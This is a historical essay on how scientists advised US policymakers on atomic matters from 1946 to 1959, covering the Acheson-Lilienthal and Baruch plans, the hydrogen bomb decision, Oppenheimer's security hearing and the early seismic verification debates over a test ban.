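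The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would also run the mines, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could do other atomic work under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to judge a government's intentions. If governments mined uranium themselves, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal", whatever they said it was for. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". A secret programme would need many large and unusual installations, and the consultants thought it would be impossible to hide them all.

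Ownership would also resolve the consultants' objection about staff, because engineers who built reactors for the authority would keep up with the science and notice odd things during ordinary work, which a force of policemen would not. In case the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, the consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that none would gain a large advantage.

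This is one of the clearest cases of problem-specific knowledge from the period. Diplomats had asked how they could know whether a country was keeping its promise, and the consultants replaced that question with one about whether mines and factories existed. But they wrote that they had not tried to settle the questions that would arise in getting other countries to agree, though a negotiator would need answers to those too. Their plan would also have required a large concession from Stalin, because foreign geologists would have a permanent right to survey any region again as knowledge advanced.

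### Denaturing

A power reactor contains material that might go into a bomb, so a strict reading of "dangerous" would have made the international authority the owner of every nuclear power station in the world. Oppenheimer's solution was denaturing, in which the authority would supply only uranium-235 or plutonium that it had made unsuitable for bombs by mixing in another isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight. Because isotopes behave alike chemically, a thief would need a separation plant to remove the added one.

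Because of denaturing, the consultants could class many power reactors as safe enough for national or private hands. They estimated that a government that seized one might need two or three years to turn the fuel into a few bombs. The safe reactors would depend on dangerous ones for their fuel, with about one kilowatt generated in a dangerous reactor for each kilowatt generated in a safe one. Roughly half of any large atomic power industry could therefore be left open to countries and companies.

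The report stated that someone could remove the denaturant and that future discoveries might make denatured material explosive, but newspaper readers took away a simpler message, and other scientists soon objected. Within two weeks of the report's publication on 28 March, Groves had gathered twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, to issue a clarification (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). The group estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, or only months if the plants already existed. Some denatured material would still make a weapon, though a much weaker one. The scientists advised against counting on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. The value of denaturing therefore depended on being able to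 find hidden plants, the problem the consultants had set out to escape.

Denaturing later proved a weaker safeguard than the board had expected. Mixing in enough uranium-238 does make uranium useless for a bomb, and most power reactors now run on such a mixture, but a country with its own enrichment plant can reverse the dilution. Denaturing works less well for plutonium, because the mixture of isotopes from a power reactor makes a bomb harder to design but does not prevent one. Zaidi and Dafoe call the reliance on denaturing misguided and think the consultants could plausibly have foreseen the problem. The board's best-qualified member made the error, and no other member was well placed to catch it. It did not cause the negotiations to fail, because the Soviet Union objected on other grounds.

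### Baruch's changes

The consultants showed Acheson's committee a draft in early March. The committee pressed for more detail on the transition to international control, and in the final version, dated 16 March, the United States would hand over information and plants in stages. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. All five committee members signed the covering letter, in which they called the report the "most constructive analysis" of the question they had seen. Groves signed although he had opposed appointing the consultants. Byrnes published the report as a basis for discussion and said it was not a statement of policy.

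Truman named Bernard Baruch as the American representative on 18 March, the day after Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, attributes the choice to the Senate's nervousness about giving away atomic information. The chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing once he had given written assurances that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress. Truman had picked someone the Senate trusted, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he soon regretted the choice.

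Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he staffed his delegation mainly with friends from banking and business. He asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to remain available to him, but they declined, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise him in public. They met with his delegation a few times but did not collaborate regularly. One of Baruch's deputies, the banker John Hancock, was glad to do without the scientists, whom he called "unbending" and thought as rigid in politics as in physics. Wu's account suggests that the scientists, already distant from Truman, also gave up some of the access they had. They could not easily bypass Baruch and appeal to Truman, because Oppenheimer was the only physicist famous enough, and Truman disliked him.

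Baruch addressed the UN commission on 14 June. His speech, reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), owed a great deal to the consultants. It included an Atomic Development Authority with exclusive rights over dangerous work, and it used their phrase "unambiguous danger signal". Baruch also remarked that the public had overestimated denaturing. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. Normally, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could block action by voting against it. Baruch reasoned that a country which seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left too little time for long debates. Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later with a proposal that began from disarmament.

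| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns or leases the deposits and does the mining | The authority has "dominion" over supplies, with more room for private firms | No international ownership |
| American bombs | The United States chooses when, during the transition, to stop making them | Production stops and disposal begins once control is working | Destroyed within three months |
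| Penalties | Left open; other countries respond to the warning, alone or together | Fixed in the treaty | Set by each country's own laws |
| Veto | Left open | None on atomic violations | Kept |

The attack on the veto was probably a mistake. Time's *Faces to the Sun* describes a warm reception for the speech, after which delegates muttered in corners that the veto clause was "unrealistic". Acheson, columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all thought the clause pointless. Wallace argued that if one country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they judged necessary, including going to war, and a Security Council vote could not stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which made it hard for him to give way. The clause was also easy for Gromyko to attack. According to Wu, it was the only part of the American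 proposal he answered directly on 19 June.

Wallace had a more serious complaint about the order of events. The Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, he said, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium deposits. Baruch was asking it to give up both at once, while the United States kept its bombs and decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early survey of Soviet resources as one of Baruch's hawkish additions. But Acheson's committee had also expected the authority to take over raw materials first, so the imbalance predated Baruch's changes.

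### Whether better advice could have produced agreement

In the autumn a scientific committee of the UN commission reported that nothing in the available facts suggested that effective control was technically impossible. It took no position on whether control was politically possible. The committee's Soviet member called the conclusions hypothetical because the information, most of which came from the United States, was incomplete. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes the wider debate as one "in name only", with neither side showing any inclination to move in the six months after the opening speeches. At the end of December ten members of the commission voted for a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could go no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

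Soviet records show that a scientist also tried to influence the Soviet position. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and to Lavrentii Beria. He warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject any verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a new Soviet point calling for permanent inspection bodies. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* presumes that the timing of Stalin's remark was no coincidence. If so, Skobeltsyn improved the Soviet case but did not change Stalin's plans. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would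 never have given it up.

This is the main reason to accept Zaidi and Dafoe's view that better policymaking would probably not have brought agreement. They also point out that, under any such scheme, monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have opened Soviet territory to foreigners, which Stalin regarded as a danger in itself. The consultants' plan was technically better than inspection alone, but it had the same problem because it would have put foreign staff permanently in charge of Soviet mines. Wu criticises American policymakers for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.

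On the American side, advice may have mattered more. Bush and Conant had predicted in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive. Truman preferred Groves's estimate, which from late 1945 was usually twenty years. Groves based it partly on his belief that the United States and its allies could corner the world's good uranium ore, and he kept that effort secret, so his critics could not challenge the assumption. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. If Truman had expected a Soviet bomb that soon, he might have offered more in 1946, but he would still have faced a public that wanted its troops home. The army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and the bomb looked like a cheap replacement for them. Vaynman also describes a Soviet demand that Washington disarm before any international authority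 existed, which no likely American president would have accepted. By the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer had given up, and he asked Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from the talks.

### The campaign for civilian control

While the consultants worked in private, less senior scientists were fighting over who would run atomic energy in the United States. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the army backed and which would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported the bill, but most of the younger scientists from the wartime laboratories did not. They formed associations, raised money, and took their case to legislators, newspapers and radio audiences. The historian Jessica Wang, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, writes that the thirty or so who went to Washington "built influence in excess of their numbers".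 The May-Johnson bill stalled, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control.

In February 1946, reports of a Soviet spy ring in Canada and the United States nearly reversed this. Groves may have leaked the story, though Zaidi and Dafoe also mention the FBI as a possible source. Support for military control rose, and Truman declined to back the civilian side. Even so, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in July and Truman signed in August, set up a full-time civilian commission whose members the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. A military committee could advise on weapons, but the commission had the final say.

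Liberals in Congress also favoured civilian control, for their own reasons, and nobody can say how the vote would have gone without the scientists' campaign. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts need the trust of someone who can decide. The scientists whom officials trusted most were on the losing side, while the winners had no patron in the White House and relied on the public's respect for the people who had built the bomb. Public respect could influence Congress, where several hundred people shared the decision and had to face voters. It could not change Baruch's instructions, which depended on Truman and a few people around him, and it had even less chance of influencing Stalin.

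Their victory was also incomplete. The scientists had largely failed to persuade the public that there was no single "atomic secret" to guard. In a September 1945 poll, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret with other countries, although 90 per cent doubted that the United States could keep it for long. The Act reflected the wish to keep the secret. It created a category of "restricted data" and set penalties for passing such data on with the aim of harming the United States or helping a foreign country. It also banned exchanges with foreign countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Wu suggests that these clauses may have made other governments doubt American sincerity at the UN, while the choice of civilian control may have reassured them.

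The campaign also harmed diplomacy. The historian Barton Bernstein, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, found that in 1946 American scientists gave far more energy and thought to civilian control than to examining their government's plans for international control. The people best able to criticise the Acheson-Lilienthal Report or organise against Baruch's changes were busy with Congress. The dispute had also set them against the senior scientists who knew the officials.

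### How officials judged the scientists

Truman formed a low opinion of Oppenheimer in October 1945, when Oppenheimer came to his office feeling guilty about the bomb. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist" who had spent most of the visit wringing his hands. Oppenheimer worked on the 1946 plan because Acheson's committee wanted him, and his influence extended roughly as far as the committee's. The diplomat George Kennan had helped turn Washington against cooperation with Stalin with his long telegram from Moscow in February 1946. He met members of the scientists' movement that summer and reported in August that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens".

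Kennan's criticism had some basis, because the scientists' proposals said little about why Stalin would accept them, and the consultants had left that question to others. But the men who considered themselves realists did not judge much better. Truman believed Groves about the Soviet bomb, Baruch staked his position on the veto, which hardly mattered, and Kennan himself thought that diplomacy, conflict or even a Soviet collapse might slow or stop Soviet atomic work. Acheson, who spent weeks on the problem with Oppenheimer, valued the scientists' work far more than Truman did after one meeting. But long acquaintance did not always help. Groves had worked with these scientists for years, yet he used his control of secret information to discredit several of them, including Oppenheimer and Szilard.

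Doubts about the scientists' loyalty did more lasting damage than doubts about their judgement. Many of them had foreign friends and left-of-centre politics, and they disliked secrecy on principle. In March 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee denounced the physicist Edward Condon, who directed the National Bureau of Standards, as a weak link in atomic security. That year the Justice Department also considered prosecuting Szilard under a law against private negotiation with foreign governments, for publishing an open letter to Stalin. Oppenheimer kept his position then, but lost his security clearance in 1954.

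## The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's loss of access, 1949 to 1954

After his work on international control, Oppenheimer kept one important post, as chairman of the General Advisory Committee. Truman had appointed its nine scientists and engineers to advise the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the commission nearly always followed the committee's advice on technical questions.

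The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended that period of agreement. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, a financier and one of the five commissioners, proposed an intensive effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". Unlike a fission bomb, it would get much of its energy by fusing light nuclei, such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He asked the commission to consult Oppenheimer's committee.

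### The committee's report

The General Advisory Committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949, with only Glenn Seaborg absent. Its members understood the Super as a fission bomb that would heat a mass of deuterium until it ignited. They thought it would almost certainly also need tritium, a form of hydrogen that ignites more easily but has to be made in reactors. Nobody knew whether the deuterium would burn, and no experiment short of a full test could settle the question. Even so, the members gave a determined effort a "better than even chance" of producing a weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

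If it worked, the bomb would have no natural limit on its explosive power, because its makers could always add more cheap deuterium. The committee's members discussed weapons with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs, but only 20 to 100 times the area of damage. The area grows more slowly because the radius of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy multiplies the radius by ten and the area by a hundred. This helps explain why the committee was unsure whether the Super would destroy more per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs.

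None of the eight members present endorsed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and all of them hoped the weapon could be avoided. In the same report they called for studies of how to make more fissionable material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

Members of the General Advisory Committee disagreed about how to renounce the Super, and wrote two annexes. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. They argued that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that American restraint would set an example. They dealt with the Soviet Union in a few sentences, saying that it might not have such a bomb within a decade, that an American programme would not deter it from trying, and that the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

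Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who wrote the minority annex, condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They wrote that even without inspectors, the United States could probably detect the test any other power would need to conduct. Their proposal thus gave Truman a condition he could check, whereas the majority asked him to give up the weapon whatever Stalin did.

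### The case for the bomb

Edward Teller had worked on the idea of a hydrogen bomb since 1942 and was its most committed scientific advocate. He and the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez lobbied in Washington for a crash programme. They found an ally in Senator McMahon, who had sponsored civilian control in 1946 and now chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

In a letter to Truman in November, McMahon pointed to a contradiction in the opponents' case. They called the Super a new kind of horror, yet said ordinary atomic bombs could do its work. He calculated that it would take about 143 fission bombs to destroy the 1,000 square miles that one Super might destroy, and he saw no moral difference between the two attacks. He also noted that some of the same scientists had correctly predicted an early Soviet atomic bomb and were now suggesting that a Soviet Super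 might be a decade away.

He dismissed an agreement without inspection as "a mere paper pledge". It would abandon the demand for inspection that the United States had made since 1946, and advisers had told him that distant instruments could not detect the remains of the fusion fuel. He added that if the Soviet Union were far ahead, learning that it was about to succeed would do little good. The argument about detection was the weakest, because when the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, American analysts identified it as thermonuclear from the debris.

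Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued more briefly that the United States should be as well armed as any possible enemy, and that a "government of atheists" would not hold back on moral grounds. He quoted a June 1945 report in which the wartime Scientific Panel, whose members included Oppenheimer and Fermi, recommended research on thermonuclear reactions. The commission had warned that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss wrote that new studies put the number at many hundreds.

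The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. They wanted first to find out whether the bomb was feasible.

### How the two sides reached Truman

The committee's advice reached Truman quickly and through its official channel, when the commissioners sent him a memorandum on 9 November with the committee's report attached. *Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Lilienthal, 1949) recorded a vote of three to two against developing the Super "at this time". Lilienthal, now the commission's chairman, was in the majority with Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and to develop the Super if that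 failed.

The memorandum presented the opponents' case poorly. All five commissioners agreed on several technical points, including that the Russians could probably build a Super in about the same time as the Americans and that the United States would be able to detect the first Soviet test. Fermi and Rabi's proposal depended on that ability to detect a test. But the commissioners summarised the proposal in one sentence that left out detection, so Truman would have had to find the connection himself in an appendix.

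The supporters used several channels at once. Strauss spoke to his friend Sidney Souers, Truman's senior aide on national security, and Truman, through Souers, encouraged Strauss to bring the matter forward. McMahon wrote to the president directly and hinted at trouble in Congress if Truman refused. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, sent Truman the chiefs' paper. In *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, Hewlett and Duncan refer to a "military-Congressional alliance". The members of the General Advisory Committee had accepted an order of strict secrecy and did not lobby, which Rabi later regretted.

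On 19 November Truman asked Lilienthal, Johnson and Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, to advise him. Truman's naval aide, Robert Dennison, had suggested that they work with people of the calibre of Oppenheimer, Conant and George Kennan. They relied instead on staff from their own agencies, who kept to their agencies' concerns. Bundy suspects that someone wanted a more controllable process, though he offers no document to prove it. Whatever the reason, the choice of staff meant that nobody with the standing to propose a different course took part.

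By 19 January 1950 Truman had told Acheson that the chiefs' position "made good sense". The three advisers met him for seven minutes on 31 January. Lilienthal began to explain his reservations, and Truman cut him short. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), he said only that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons". In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

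### Why the committee lost

Opponents of the hydrogen bomb had fewer channels to Truman than its supporters did, and Truman had disliked Oppenheimer since 1945. But poor access cannot explain why they also failed to persuade Acheson, who respected Oppenheimer, talked at length with him and Conant, and shared their dismay at the weapon. Acheson could not see why Stalin would hold back if the United States did, and by Bundy's account neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave him a solid reason.

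The majority's answer to Truman's question was that a Soviet Super would not matter much, because American atomic bombs could deter its use. The argument was respectable, but officials had little means of judging it. Even Kennan, who ran the State Department's policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. The members had also weakened their argument by describing the Super as a threat to the human race, which made it hard to believe that it would not matter if one side had it.

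Herbert York, a physicist who later directed a weapons laboratory that Teller had campaigned for, compared the American and Soviet tests. He concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet thermonuclear test and still caught up in time. Bundy finds York's technical argument convincing, but he thinks waiting was not politically viable because no president could have survived a Soviet breakthrough after choosing to stay out of the race.

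Politics narrowed the choice. China had fallen to the Communists, Truman's critics accused him of weakness, and he wanted to decide before a public debate began. In a recent book reviewed in The Cipher Brief's *The Burden of the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein attributes the decision to domestic politics and the fear of a Soviet lead. Klaus Fuchs's confession that he had spied for the Soviet Union does not explain the decision, although it is a popular explanation. Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed four days before the announcement, when Truman had already made up his mind.

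A developed version of Fermi and Rabi's proposal might have changed the discussion, because it addressed the question Truman asked. Bundy imagines a ban on thermonuclear tests, which each side could have monitored from outside the other's territory. No official asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and they did not press the idea. Oppenheimer understood it, but he warned Kennan that any plan less strict than the 1946 plan would be too controversial to win approval in time. There is no sign that Stalin hesitated about his own programme, and he might well have refused. But the proposal would have done the United States little harm, since Dean had already suggested publishing a Soviet refusal as evidence of American good faith.

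Bundy also blames the hostility between the two camps. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote that the United States would have to explore the Super, and nine days later he signed a statement that it should never build one. Bundy thinks disgust at the lobbying by Teller, Lawrence and Strauss pushed Oppenheimer into a position that was easy to reject.

### The design of 1951

For a year after Truman's order, the committee's technical doubts looked justified. The physicist Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues calculated that Teller's design would need far more tritium than he had assumed, and that the deuterium would probably lose heat too fast to keep burning. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) admitted that, as of August, it was "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or made economic sense.

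Early in 1951 Ulam suggested using the explosion of one bomb to compress a separate mass of fuel before igniting it. Teller realised that the X-rays from the first bomb could do this, because they would cross the gap and surround the fuel before the blast arrived. Compression brings the nuclei closer together, so they react faster and much of the fuel burns before its heat can escape. This two-stage arrangement became known as the Teller-Ulam design.

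Oppenheimer stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb and later testified that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". His change of mind shows that his earlier opposition had rested heavily on the poor design, even though he had also written about genocide. By then, however, Truman had settled the policy and American troops were fighting in Korea.

Early in 1952 Vannevar Bush still saw a chance for an agreement. He argued privately that the first full test would end any hope of blocking the weapon, and he took the case to Acheson, who thought the programme had too much momentum to stop. The United States exploded its first two-stage device on 1 November 1952, with a yield of about ten megatons, some 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet device of August 1953 was much smaller and used a different design. The first Soviet two-stage test came in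 November 1955.

McMahon's forecast of success by early 1952 was only months too early, and the bomb was achieved within the five years the committee had forecast. That success depended on an invention that nobody had foreseen, and the bomb that Truman's advisers argued about in 1949 would probably not have worked.

### The hearing of 1954

Oppenheimer's influence declined before he lost his clearance. His term on the General Advisory Committee expired in 1952, and Truman did not reappoint him. According to the encyclopaedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Commission*, McMahon prompted that decision. The same year, the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, which Teller had demanded and Oppenheimer's committee had opposed. Officials who disliked the established experts now had others to consult. Oppenheimer remained a consultant to the commission, with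 access to secret papers when it wanted his advice.

In November 1953 William Borden, who had helped McMahon write to Truman about the Super, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. Strauss, whom Eisenhower had made chairman of the commission, let Oppenheimer choose between resigning and facing charges, and he chose to face them.

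All but one of the roughly two dozen charges against Oppenheimer concerned his Communist friends and relatives and his dealings with security officers. The most damaging went back to 1943, when his friend Haakon Chevalier mentioned a man who could pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part, but he delayed reporting the approach and then told army investigators a false story to protect Chevalier. The commission's last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after Truman's decision, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

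A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a former secretary of the army, heard the case in April and May 1954. The procedure was unfair. Before the hearing began, the board studied FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance to see. The FBI also listened to his conversations with his lawyers and sent reports to Strauss. Bush and Conant protested that the government was punishing a man for his opinions. Teller testified that he would feel "more secure" if public matters rested in other hands.

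The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June, one day before his consulting contract expired, the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one. The majority cited defects of character and his associations, and said they had not relied on his advice about the hydrogen bomb. Smyth, the only dissenter, had also voted against the Super in 1949.

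Oppenheimer's advice still probably did much to bring about the case against him. The commissioners, including Strauss, had reviewed most of the old security allegations in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. By 1954 the rules were stricter and the fear of spies was greater, but he had also made determined enemies over the Super, and several of them drove the case forward. The air force also resented his support for battlefield weapons and air defence, because they competed with its bombers for money and material. Opposition to the Super was not enough by itself to end a career. Rabi, who had called the weapon evil, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee, but he had no Chevalier affair for opponents to use.

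Gray's reasoning threatened other advisers more directly than the verdict did. He accepted that Oppenheimer had a right to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb, but wrote that anyone advising on such matters must genuinely believe that the country needs "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy observes that Eisenhower would have failed this test. An official who applied it would hear only from experts who agreed with him on the main question.

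It is hard to measure how many scientists became more cautious, since few people record the advice they decide not to give. Scientists had also come under pressure before the hearing. Von Hippel describes heavy surveillance, after Fuchs's confession in 1950, of those who favoured arms control. He also describes a decline, lasting until 1970, in the Federation of American Scientists, which had grown out of the campaign for civilian control. After Teller testified, many physicists shunned him, and he turned increasingly to military and conservative allies, who would eventually include Ronald Reagan.

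Oppenheimer died in 1967 without regaining his clearance. On 16 December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the secretary of energy, vacated the decision against him, saying that the commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly.

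## White House science advisers and the nuclear test ban, 1957 to 1963

By the mid-1950s many of the officials who advised President Eisenhower on nuclear testing wanted it to continue. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials argued that tests kept American weapons ahead of Soviet ones. Eisenhower was less certain. In May 1954 he told his National Security Council that a moratorium might improve the country's reputation, because "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that he was nevertheless reluctant to oppose the commission, and the matter stalled.

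### A committee in the White House

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind in science. Eisenhower responded by making James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his science adviser. He also moved an existing panel of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which President Nixon abolished in 1973. Most members kept their posts in universities and companies, so their careers did not depend on the Atomic Energy Commission or its weapons laboratories. They still had first-hand knowledge of the subject. Hans Bethe, the Cornell physicist who led the early work on testing, had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, succeeded Killian in 1959, and Jerome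 Wiesner, an electrical engineer, followed in 1961 under President Kennedy.

Killian usually gave a question to a small panel of specialists who could see the secret data, and took their answer to the president or his senior officials. Early in 1958 Bethe chaired a panel on whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests, with members from the commission and the Defense Department. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales 1996), the panel thought monitors could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons (a kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT) if they had 24 stations in the Soviet Union and some mobile inspection teams. Teller complained, with some justification, that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating. The panel also included no diplomats, although how much risk of cheating to accept was a political question.

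PSAC then took up the military argument for testing. According to an account of its work in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents, it advised in April that the United States would keep its technical lead for at least several years if both sides stopped after that year's Hardtack tests, and could not keep it otherwise. Strauss had told Eisenhower that the country would lose its lead if testing stopped, but PSAC, which had the same secret information, told him the opposite.

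Strauss, who had recently left the commission, went to see Eisenhower on 20 August 1958 to argue against a moratorium. Eisenhower answered that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". Strauss had used a friend on Truman's staff to bypass Oppenheimer's committee in 1949, but by 1958 the scientists who disagreed with him had a place on the White House staff.

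### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Governments could detect most atmospheric and underwater tests from outside Soviet territory, because air carries debris and sound over great distances and water carries sound well. If a bomb was buried deeply enough, they could detect it only from the shaking of the ground. When the experts began work in 1958, they had records of just one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, fired in Nevada in September 1957.

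The first wave to reach a distant seismometer is the P-wave, which travels through the Earth much like sound through air. Seismologists compare its arrival times at several stations to work out where it started. In 1958 they had only one accepted way to tell whether an explosion or an earthquake had caused it. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should move upwards first. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should move downwards first. One clear downward first movement therefore rules out an explosion, but recording only upward ones is much weaker evidence for one, because there may be no station where the ground moved downwards, or its recording may be too noisy to read.

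Small tests are hard to identify partly because the ground is always moving slightly, which can hide the first swing of a weak signal even when the larger swings after it are visible. Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones, and Richards and Zavales estimate that about ten a day produce waves comparable to Rainier's. The commission at first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles away. After seismologists protested, it conceded that a station in Alaska had recorded the test at about 2,300 miles. But the Alaskan record for that day contained many other signals of similar size, and a seismologist who did not know when to look could hardly have picked out the bomb.

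### The Geneva system

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet first, and called their studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, but American officials meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was possible.

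The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The American delegation was politically balanced. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth describes its chairman, James Fisk, as neutral, while Ernest Lawrence opposed a ban and Robert Bacher, a member of PSAC, moderately favoured one. The Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, whereas the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

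The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Western experts replied that a host country could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires in its own instruments. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations, which Fedorov called unacceptable. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more, and both sides agreed to recommend a system based on it.

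Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the other 10 per cent. Soviet experts expected about 20 such events a year, and the Americans thought there might be 100. For each one, a team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or whether a country could veto a visit.

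The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year and to open treaty negotiations on 31 October. The timing is good evidence that the experts' report affected his decision. But he had been interested in a moratorium since 1954, and he was under pressure to respond to the Soviet halt. The scientists' main contribution was to give him technical grounds for overruling the commission and the Pentagon.

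### New data and the big hole

In October 1958, just before the moratorium began, the United States conducted several more underground tests in a series called Hardtack II. Air Force seismologists concluded that the Rainier data had been misleading, and that an explosion of a given size produced weaker waves than the Geneva experts had assumed. If so, a five-kiloton test would resemble smaller, much more common earthquakes, and the first ground movement it caused would be harder to read. In December Fisk told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than those from Rainier, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. A panel of seismologists reviewed the analysis at Killian's suggestion, and PSAC published the conclusion on 5 January 1959. American negotiators told Tsarapkin that the Geneva network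 would identify tests reliably only down to about 20 kilotons.

PSAC had undermined an agreement it wanted. It could hardly have hidden the data and kept the president's confidence, but Secretary of State John Foster Dulles foresaw that the Soviet side would see the change as "a breach of faith".

The new analysis was badly wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, seismologists knew that the true figure was about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of small earthquakes and underestimated both the strength of the waves from explosions and the sensitivity of a good network. Soviet scientists had challenged his numbers from the start. According to Burr and Montford, the Air Force work was so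 classified that several years passed before a review found that it had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes.

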